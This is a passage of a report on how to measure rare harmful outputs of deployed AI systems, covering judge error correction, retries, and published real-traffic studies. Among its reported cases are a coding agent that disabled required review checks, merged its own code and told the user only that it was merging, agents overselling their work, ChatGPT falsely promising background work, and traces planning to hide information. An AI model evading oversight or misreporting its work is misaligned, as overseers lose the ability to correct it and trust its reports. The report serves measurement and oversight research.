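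The categories also have to be fine enough. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations to find out whether a change in topics explained a rise in potentially distorting conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. High-risk topics had become more common, but the rates within those topics had also risen, so the change in topics can't fully explain the rise. This doesn't show that Claude became worse, because people discussing the same topic may have become more willing to reveal distress, or different users may have started to leave ratings.

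Without such an adjustment, comparisons between models can be worthless. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports results for several models but warns against comparing them, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

### Retries and adaptation

Someone who wants a harmful reply can ask again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one in 50 attempts is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This per-user rate is much closer to what a determined person can achieve than the per-reply rate of 1%.

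The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 1% chance. If 1% is an average over many prompts, repeating a single prompt will usually succeed less often than the calculation predicts. In the extreme case, where one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do, 50 repeats of a randomly chosen prompt still succeed only 1% of the time. AI agents' results on ordinary tasks show some of this pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. In 83% of cases, an agent either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run, whereas about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. Those tests measured success at useful work, so the figure for harmful requests could be quite different.

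But real users also reword a request after a refusal, split it into harmless-looking parts, or copy a wording that worked for someone else. Their chances of success can rise with each attempt, so 39% could be too low.

Users who keep retrying can also cancel out the benefit of a safer model. Suppose everyone who makes a risky request keeps trying until it works. At a 2% failure rate, they need 50 attempts on average, and if the developer cuts the rate to 1%, they need 100. The same number of people get what they wanted, but they send twice as many risky prompts. In the earlier example, the risky share would rise from 0.1% to about 0.2%, and risky prompts would still produce about 2 harmful replies per 100,000. Standardising to the old mix would show these harmful replies halving, but the measured rate would not reflect the improvement.

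Most people probably don't try 100 times. If some give up, the safeguard prevents harm. If they also stop making such requests in future, risky requests become a smaller share of the total, and the measured rate falls by more than the model's improvement alone would cause. Users' reactions can therefore raise or lower the rate after a change in safeguards.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent takes many actions for each request, and any of them could break a rule. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. If each step has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful action, a 200-step task has about a one-in-500 chance of including one. A company that moved its customers from chat to agents could report the same rate per step even though the rate per task had risen 200-fold.

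*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applied similar reasoning to ordinary failure. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines during a task. Zhao argues that the success rates can't show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a declining risk.

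Zhao also found that the risk of a step can depend on the length of the whole task. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. None of this work measured harmful actions, but it is a good reason not to estimate a task's risk by multiplying a per-step rate by the number of steps. Judging a sample of whole tasks avoids the assumption that the per-step rate stays the same as tasks get longer.

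### Whose rate is it?

The overall rate R is unconditional and covers all traffic, while f is the failure rate conditional on the prompt being risky.

The case for the unconditional rate is that it tracks what happens to the public. If a new jailbreak (a wording that gets around a model's safeguards) spreads online and harmful replies triple, people face more harm even though the model hasn't changed. The unconditional rate also includes failures on ordinary prompts, which a test of risky prompts would miss. These failures make up a third of the total in the first version of the example.

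But a company can lower the rate without making anything safer. Suppose the company in the example adds its old model to an email program, and the new prompts, all ordinary, double its traffic. The risky share falls to 0.05% and the rate drops from 3 to 2 per 100,000, but the number of harmful replies rises by a third, from 3 in the original 100,000 to 4 in 200,000.

A conditional rate, measured only on risky prompts, isn't diluted by harmless requests, and it is a better guide than the overall rate to whether a new model is an improvement. But changes in it reflect changes in the model only if the risky prompts stay the same, and someone has to decide which prompts count as risky. An attack success rate from red-teaming is conditional in a narrower sense, because it also depends on how hard the testers tried.

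Conditional results are also easy to misread when the baseline isn't reported. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in tests of long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, which would cut failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three-quarters. Neither result is enough to estimate how many ChatGPT users get an unsafe reply, because that also depends on how often such conversations occur.

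## How do a judge's mistakes distort a small rate?

The error margins so far account for random variation in the sample but not for the judge's mistakes. When harmful outputs are rare, these mistakes can badly distort the estimated rate, as in the earlier example with ten false alarms for every real case.

A judge can miss a harmful output, which lowers its recall, or flag a harmless one, which raises its false positive rate (FPR). If a share R of all outputs is harmful, the remaining 1 − R is harmless, and the judge flags some of each:

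measured rate = recall × R + FPR × (1 − R).

Dobi and colleagues consider a case in which R is 0.1%, the FPR is also 0.1%, and recall is 90%. Out of a million outputs, 1,000 are harmful, and the judge flags 900 of them. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is therefore 1,899 per million, or about 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. The same judge does much worse as the true rate falls:

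| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.10% | 0.09% |

The top row looks accurate only because the missed outputs and the false alarms happen to cancel out. In the bottom row, the measured rate comes almost entirely from the judge's false alarms. If the true rate rose tenfold, to ten in a million, the measured rate would rise by less than 1%.

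Low recall distorts a small rate less than false positives do. At worst, the judge misses every harmful output, whereas false positives can inflate a small rate a thousandfold. If recall in the 0.1% case fell from 90% to 50%, the measured rate would be 0.15%, which is closer to the true rate even though the judge is worse. Pinterest therefore writes its judge's instructions to minimize false positives, subject to a minimum recall.

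OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same difficulty in detecting conversations that show signs of a mental health crisis. It compares them to a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Correcting the measured rate

If we know the judge's recall and FPR, we can solve the formula for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

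R = (measured rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

In Pinterest's case, that is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which gives exactly 0.1%.

People have to estimate the FPR by checking a sample of the judge's labels. Suppose they check 5,000 harmless outputs and find that the judge wrongly flagged five. The estimated FPR is 0.1%, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. At the low end, the corrected rate is about 0.17%. At the high end, the FPR is larger than the measured rate, so the formula gives a negative number and the corrected rate is set to zero.

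Uncertainty about recall matters much less. A check of 100 harmful outputs would estimate a recall of 90% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, but this adds only 0.003 points of error to the corrected rate. The check of 5,000 harmless outputs adds about 0.05 points, half the rate. Pinterest therefore bases the size of its validation samples on the number of harmless items. It publishes the uncorrected rate internally until the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, then applies the correction.

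To keep the error that the FPR introduces to about a tenth of the true rate, people would have to label about 100,000 harmless outputs. With that many labels, they could estimate a rate of 0.1% about as precisely without a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the condition under which a corrected judge beats human labels alone. For a rare event and a judge with 90% recall, the FPR must be below roughly 70% of the true rate. At a true rate of one in a million, correcting a judge with an FPR of 0.1% would take more than a thousand times as many human labels as direct counting.

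Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. None met the condition there, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The validation sample also has to resemble the traffic. Suppose 80% of replies are about code, where the judge's FPR is 0.02%, and 20% are about chemistry, where it is 0.42%. The overall FPR is 0.1%. A validation set split evenly between the two topics would give an estimate of 0.22%, and the correction would again produce a negative rate. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the validation sample with the same probabilities as the main sample and applying the same weights.

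Published corrections for judge error can rest on very few negative examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether items from different peer reviews were similar. The study estimated the judge's false positive rate from 94 dissimilar pairs, three of which the judge got wrong, and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Three errors in 94 are consistent with a false positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%. That uncertainty may be tolerable when the event is common, but it would make the correction useless for an event with a rate of 0.1%.

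An evaluator also can't safely use a judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct its grades for another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimates put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen with one judge and 22 with the other. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result appeared statistically significant.

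The same could happen between two releases of a chatbot. If the new version discussed dangerous subjects more openly without breaking any rules, the judge's FPR might rise from 0.1% to 0.15%. In Pinterest's case, the measured rate would then go from 0.19% to 0.24% with no increase in harmful outputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating recall and FPR separately. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its rate on the full set:

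estimate = judge's rate on the full set − (judge's rate − human rate) on the human-labeled sample.

In Pinterest's case, the judge's rate would exceed the human rate by about 0.09 percentage points on average, so the estimate would be 0.19% − 0.09% = 0.10%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it only as far as the judge deserves:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the full set − judge's rate on the human-labeled sample).

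Setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out of the estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The evaluator picks the λ that gives the smallest variance.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. For some combinations of judge and models, intervals based on the judge's raw labels never contained the true value.

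These votes were split almost evenly between the models, and the paper's simulations covered true rates from 10% to 90%. Its variance formulas give less encouraging results for rare events. In Pinterest's case, ordinary PPI has a standard error about 5% larger than using human labels alone, even with unlimited judge labels. PPI++ reduces the standard error by about 24%. With an FPR of 0.01%, PPI++ would more than halve the standard error, but at a true rate of one in a million and an FPR of 0.1%, it would barely help.

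Lee and colleagues show that PPI is also biased when the human-labeled sample has a different share of harmful outputs from the traffic, while Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased as long as the judge's recall and FPR don't change. Evaluators have good reason to add harmful examples to their validation sets, but if half the examples were harmful, unweighted PPI would estimate the 0.1% rate at about 5%. The reweighting that Pinterest applies to its main sample also corrects this bias, and it allows a more efficient design in which people mostly label outputs the judge flagged.

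### Checking flagged and unflagged outputs

In this design, the judge filters the outputs and people decide which of the flagged ones are harmful. In Pinterest's case, they would review all 1,899 flagged outputs and confirm 900. This removes the false positives and leaves a rate of 0.09%, which is too low only because the judge missed 100 harmful outputs. The work is manageable even for a rate of one in a million, since a sample of 100 million replies would produce about 100,000 flags, which one person could review in less than a year at a minute each.

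However, reviewing flagged outputs can't show how many harmful outputs the judge missed, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Even if every unflagged output were harmful, the flagged outputs and their labels would look the same, so no calculation based on them can rule this out. People also have to check a random sample of unflagged outputs.

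If reviewers check 5,000 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.06% on the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. With a confirmed rate of 0.09%, that bound shows only that recall is at least 60%. In Pinterest's case, a check of 50,000 unflagged outputs would find about five harmful ones, enough to show that recall is at least 81%.

Adding the estimated misses to the confirmed flags gives the full rate. With about 52,000 human labels, the standard error would be about 5.5% of the rate, including the sampling error in the original million outputs. If the same number of labels were used on a purely random sample, the standard error would be about 14% of the rate.

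Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that, however an audit chooses which outputs to check, ruling out m missed items in a pool takes a number of labels roughly proportional to the pool's size divided by m. Their guarantees require the evaluator to fix the judge before seeing the audit labels. If the developer uses the missed outputs to improve the judge, auditing the new version requires a fresh sample.

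Counting misses found in other ways, such as through complaints, can also give an upper bound on recall. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) calculates that a moderation system whose removals are nearly all correct can't have 95% recall if confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of removals. But user reports are incomplete, so a lack of confirmed misses doesn't show that recall is high.

All these checks assume that the human labels are right. On one of Pinterest's expert-labeled test sets, a single trained reviewer's FPR was 2.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, so it was at least 2.7%. The rate on everyday content could be much lower, but even an FPR of 0.1% would add about 50 false positives to the five real misses found in the check of 50,000 unflagged outputs. An expert should therefore review every apparent miss again before it is counted.

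### Disagreement about the label

Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists assess more than 1,800 model responses in difficult mental health conversations. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two clinicians who each rejected half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, and if each rejected a fifth at random, they would agree 68% of the time.

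Disagreement is probably less common on ordinary conversations than on these, which were chosen to be hard. But the outputs that determine a small rate are often hard cases too. Dobi and colleagues found that their judge's false positives were rarely innocuous and usually came close to violating the policy. They still count them as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the policy as written.

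Suppose that, out of a million replies, all three clinicians reject 40, two of the three reject another 20, and only one rejects a further 60. The rate is 40 per million if a reply counts as harmful only when all three reject it, 60 if a majority is enough, and 120 if one objection is enough. A larger sample would make each figure more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together, so a confidence interval around the majority figure alone would leave out the largest source of uncertainty. A report could give all three figures, or the developer could clarify the rule and have the clinicians label the replies again.

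### Changes in the judge

Updating the judge can change the measured rate even if the model and its users stay the same. If an update doubled the false positive rate in Pinterest's case, the measured rate would rise from 0.19% to 0.29%. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing.

The direction of such a change is hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version updates it tested changed how severely the judge marked essays, with no consistent direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three updates on machine-learning research proposals. One made the judge more lenient. After another, the judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each. Adjusting the scores can easily correct a uniform shift, but it can't recover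 distinctions that the new judge no longer makes.

An evaluator can detect these changes by keeping a fixed set of human-labeled outputs and regularly running the current judge on it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used such a set to separate changes in the judge from changes in the product. The method detected an unannounced version change in all 60 test runs and never attributed it to the product. Its statistical test stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. The common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

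For rare events, the fixed set has to be large. Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls to the judge, which is enough to notice a collapse in scores. But if the false positive rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, 200 harmless outputs would probably produce no false alarms before or after the change. With 20,000 harmless outputs, false alarms would rise from about 20 to about 40.

### What the judge can't see

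A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors. If the same holds for harmful outputs, a judge would have low recall on the failures that the tested model is prone to.

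Adding judges helps only when they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found such judges about as correlated as those from the same company. Random human checks of unflagged outputs are a better safeguard, provided people can recognize the failures.

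Some blind spots come from missing information. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge passed a faulty answer but flagged it once it also had three relevant source passages. A judge that sees only a coding agent's final message can't tell whether the agent ran the tests it mentions.

Deception can be harder still to judge, because a deliberate falsehood and an honest mistake can have the same wording. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) therefore gave its judge the question, the answer and the reasoning trace (the text a model generates while working towards an answer). Its rule excluded ordinary errors and required evidence of an attempt to mislead.

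Traces don't always contain that evidence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes one trace with an explicit plan to hide information from the user and another that presented the concealment as offering "a different perspective". A judge could easily overlook the second. If the people who check the judge see only the final replies, they will miss many of the same cases, and the corrected rate will still be too low.

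## What rates have been measured in real use?

The few organisations that have published rates from real traffic counted very different things. OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. Sharma and colleagues looked for Claude conversations that could distort a user's judgment, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for misconduct by coding agents. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) is an outside estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online hate. It covers pictures that xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted on the social network X.

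| Study | Population and period | Unit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT traffic, autumn 2025 | User per week, and message | OpenAI's own detection system |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million consumer Claude conversations, 12–19 December 2025 | Conversation | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Coding-agent study | About 5,000 public sessions, probably from early 2026, and 3,700 private ones | Session | Claude Opus 5; GPT-5.6 Sol rechecked severe cases |
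| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 4.6 million Grok images on X, 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Image | An AI tool; people checked images of children |

### ChatGPT users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of distress and reported how much it had improved ChatGPT's replies. The last two columns show the reduction in replies that don't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, compared with an earlier version of GPT-5. The test column is calculated from the compliance scores OpenAI reported.

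| Sign | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in bad replies, real traffic | Fall in bad replies, difficult tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

With the 700 million users and 18 billion weekly messages of July 2025, the suicide row would mean about a million people and 9 million messages a week. Dividing the messages by the people would not give a reliable count per person, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The three groups of users can overlap, so the share of users in at least one of them could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

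The user and message figures describe people's states of mind, so they are closer to q, the share of risky prompts, than to a failure rate.

OpenAI gave only the relative reductions in failures, which are consistent with very different numbers of remaining failures. If 20% of replies to the 9 million suicide-related messages used to fall short, a 65% cut would leave 630,000 bad replies a week. If only 1% used to fall short, it would leave 31,500.

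OpenAI chose the test conversations because models were likely to handle them badly, and it warns that the error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary traffic. The size of an improvement can also differ between the tests and real use. For psychosis and mania, bad replies fell by 89% in the tests but by 65% in real use.

The announcement also gives no false positive rate, recall or confidence interval. A false positive rate of 0.005% would account for half of a figure as small as 0.01% of messages. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially.

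### Claude conversations that could distort judgment

Sharma and colleagues counted how often Claude takes part in three kinds of distortion. Because they had to do this without reading people's chats, they used Clio, a tool that has language models read them instead. First, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discards conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rates each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also writes a structured summary of the behaviour. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group with paraphrased quotes. The researchers see only the rates and group descriptions.

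In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. In a sample of 1.5 million, these rates correspond to roughly 1,150, 710 and 250 conversations, so sampling error is only 3% to 6% of each rate.

The judge's mistakes are a bigger worry. In the validation, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. This is a weak check on the severe category, because rating a moderate conversation as severe still counts as within one level. Moderate potential for action distortion occurred in about 1 in 113 conversations, about 53 times as often as severe potential. If Opus wrongly rated just 2% of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce about as many severe ratings as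 the study found. Opus could also have rated some severe conversations too low. The screening step keeps almost 90% of conversations with moderate or severe signs, and losing the rest lowers the measured rates somewhat.

Sharma and colleagues compare "potential" for disempowerment to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, which creates that potential even if the doctor behaves well. A transcript usually doesn't show whether the conversation really led someone away from their own values.

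The three categories differ in how much they depend on Claude's conduct. Severe reality distortion means that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, which is close to a harmful output in the sense of one that breaks a rule. The criteria for the other two mostly describe the user, such as someone who systematically hands over moral judgments to Claude or lets it make many of their decisions. Those two rates could rise solely because users rely on Claude more.

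Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, roughly a tenth of the rate for conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. Anthropic describes the signs of adopted beliefs as reasonable evidence but not confirmation. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages.

The study's screening step removes conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, because the researchers don't think Claude should empower such users. The rates may therefore leave out harms such as Claude helping someone manipulate a partner. The study also judges each conversation separately, so dependence that builds up over many short chats could look mild in each one.

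Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale by applying Claude's rate to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which gives about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion. The calculation shows how small rates add up, but it isn't an estimate for ChatGPT, which has different users and a different model.

### Coding agents in ordinary work

The coding-agent study looked for two kinds of misconduct: overselling, described earlier, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission. In one session, a project's rules required a reviewer's approval and a passing automated check before anyone could change the main copy of the code. The agent switched off both requirements, merged its own changes, and switched them back on. It told the user only that it was merging.

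| Misconduct | Public sessions | Private sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, any | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, any | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The same judge and instructions found monitor evasion about 20 times as often in the public sessions as in the private ones, which came from the researchers' own organisation.

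To avoid false alarms in the severe category, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol review every case that Opus 5 called severe. It made the best case it could for the agent, then decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers also told Opus to treat unclear cases as not severe. Both measures can only lower the severe rate, and no second model searched the sessions that Opus had passed. The researchers found misconduct by omission, such as never starting a required review, especially hard to spot. Within these sessions, the severe rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though the study doesn't report the error rates needed to confirm this.

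Applying the rates to coding agents in general is much harder. The public sessions come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of logs from developers who agreed to record their sessions in public code repositories. *SWE-chat* describes these developers as early adopters who may not represent other users. Anthropic's Claude Code produced 83% of the sessions in one release of the data, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

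Much of the data also comes from a few projects. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) filtered SWE-chat down to 716 sessions, mostly ones in which Claude Code had written all the code. A single repository accounted for about 31% of those sessions, so the researchers capped each repository at four sessions.

Severe cases were even more concentrated. One developer accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half. Without those 41, the rate would drop from 1.9% to about 1.1%. An ordinary confidence interval would badly understate the uncertainty in this rate because it treats every session as independent.

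That developer's agents may not have been unusually prone to evasion, because their sessions contained explicit rules about code review, which gave them more rules to break. The 1.9% rate also counts many other sessions that had no review or monitoring to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher. That higher rate is more relevant to a developer with strict review rules.

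More data of the same kind won't fix the selection problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined SWE-chat with 14,789 other sessions, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. This reduces the influence of any one project, but the added logs also came from public repositories, so developers who work on private company code are still missing.

### Sexualised images made by Grok

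In late December 2025, X let users edit any posted picture with Grok in one click, and many used it to undress people in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced over the next 11 days. The center's AI tool classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to 23,338.

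The arithmetic of the extrapolation is sound, but the two totals differ in precision. The sampling error for the 3 million is only about 30,000 either way. For the images of children, the 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000, so the estimate of 23,338 is not precise to its last three digits.

For the larger total, the AI tool's errors matter more than sampling error. The Center reports an F1 score of 95%, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised). The score doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. If every error was a false alarm, the true share would be about 59%, or 2.7 million images. If every error was a miss, it would be about 72%, or 3.3 million. This range is ten times as wide as the one from sampling error, but the conclusion holds throughout it because the event is so common. For images of children, people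 reviewed what the AI-assisted search had found. Their review removed false alarms but couldn't recover images the search had missed.

The definition is broad enough to include realistic pictures of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach photo could qualify. The Center didn't analyse the prompts or the original pictures, and it says it can't tell how many people had consented or how many originals were already sexualised. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, omits this caveat and describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

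A separate New York Times count, reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), was lower. The reporters used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of Grok's posts and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. This figure excludes men and children and covers nine days instead of 11, so it doesn't contradict the Center's. Both counts put the number of sexualised images in the millions.

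The company hasn't given its own number in any reply reported by the press. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that X had no immediate comment on the Center's estimate and that xAI sent an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies". *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia sued over the images, the company didn't address the count and blamed users who had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards.

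Outsiders could make these estimates only because Grok posted its pictures publicly and a large share of them qualified. A sample of 20,000 pictures would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure. The estimates don't measure how often Grok refused, since a refused request leaves no image to sample. They also exclude anything people made privately with Grok's app and website, which still allowed sexual content after X had restricted the public account.

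### The traffic outside the sample

Company samples also have gaps. Anthropic's study covers only its consumer app, so it leaves out businesses that reach Claude through an API, an interface that lets other software send prompts to a model. OpenAI doesn't say which conversations it sampled from for its October figures. If it used the same pool as for the deployment simulations, the figures exclude everyone who has opted out of model training. They would normally also exclude temporary chats, business traffic and API traffic, because OpenAI doesn't train on any of these by default.

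Some of this missing traffic is probably riskier. Someone who plans to ask for forbidden material has a reason to opt out or open a temporary chat first. API customers write their own instructions for the model, may not have the consumer app's filters, and can send thousands of reworded requests automatically. Many agents that edit files or databases also run through an API.

On the other hand, much business traffic is probably routine work such as sorting invoices, and many people opt out simply because they value their privacy. The sampled conversations can't show whether the excluded traffic is riskier, however many of them a company reads. Suppose the sampling frame covers 80% of replies, and one in a million of those is harmful. If the other 20% are ten times as likely to be harmful, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per million. A bigger sample from the same frame would only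 give a more precise estimate of the 1 per million rate within that frame.

A tenfold difference in rates between two parts of the traffic is plausible. The rate of monitor evasion differed by more than that between the public and private coding sessions, although the two groups also used different models for different work.

### Using unhappy users to find new failures

The studies so far all began with a list of things to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for failures that nobody has listed. OpenAI uses reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, identify anything ChatGPT did that might have caused the change, and group the findings into themes. Conversations in which the user's mood gets worse are about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's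 written rules for how its models should behave.

Some of these failures would be hard to find any other way. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the request could have meant either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows, and the user later reported that all the data was gone. A judge that saw only the code would probably have passed it. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. Once OpenAI knows about a failure like this, it can write a rule for it and measure its prevalence in a random sample.

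The soured conversations aren't a representative sample, so they can't be used alone to estimate that prevalence. Suppose 5% of conversations turn sour, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, the 5,000 soured ones contain 100 violations and the other 95,000 contain 950. Someone who read only the soured ones would estimate a rate of 2%, when the true rate is 1.05%, and would miss about 90% of the violations.

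OpenAI could correct for this by also judging a random sample of the other conversations and reweighting, but the gain in precision would be modest. Souring only doubles the chance of finding a violation, whereas Pinterest's risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in its samples.

The method is also weakest when the user is happy with a harmful reply. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message pleading with someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT complied, so the user had little reason to complain. The judge flagged the conversation only because the pleading in the message looked like distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

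## Can the rate be forecast before release?

A developer can measure the rate in real traffic only after people have received the harmful replies. Tests before release have mostly used prompts that someone wrote or selected to be difficult. These tests can show how a model handles such prompts, but not how often users send them. Deployment simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026, instead gives the new model a random sample of requests that people recently sent to the previous model.

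### The procedure

The method of Williams and colleagues has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the reply and everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write a new reply, in conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
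4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the judge's instructions for every category. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real traffic and compare the results.

In the notation used earlier, the forecast is Σ D_old(x) · r_sim(x), while the rate after release is Σ D_new(x) · r_new(x). D_old and D_new are the prompt distributions before and after release, r_sim is the new model's per-prompt risk in the simulation, and r_new is its per-prompt risk in the product. The forecast can be wrong if people ask different things after release or if the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product.

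The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labels only the last reply, though for misconduct such as deceiving the user it also reads the model's reasoning. Because the same judge labels the replies for both the forecast and the later rate, the two can match even if most of the flags are false alarms. The published rates are the judge's raw rates, with no Rogan-Gladen correction for its errors.

Simulating a single reply also leaves out how users would react to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

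### Predicting the direction of change

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last three models, the researchers compared forecasts with actual rates in 20 categories. Eleven covered forbidden or unsafe content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine covered misconduct, such as lying about tool use. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the researchers saw the outcomes.

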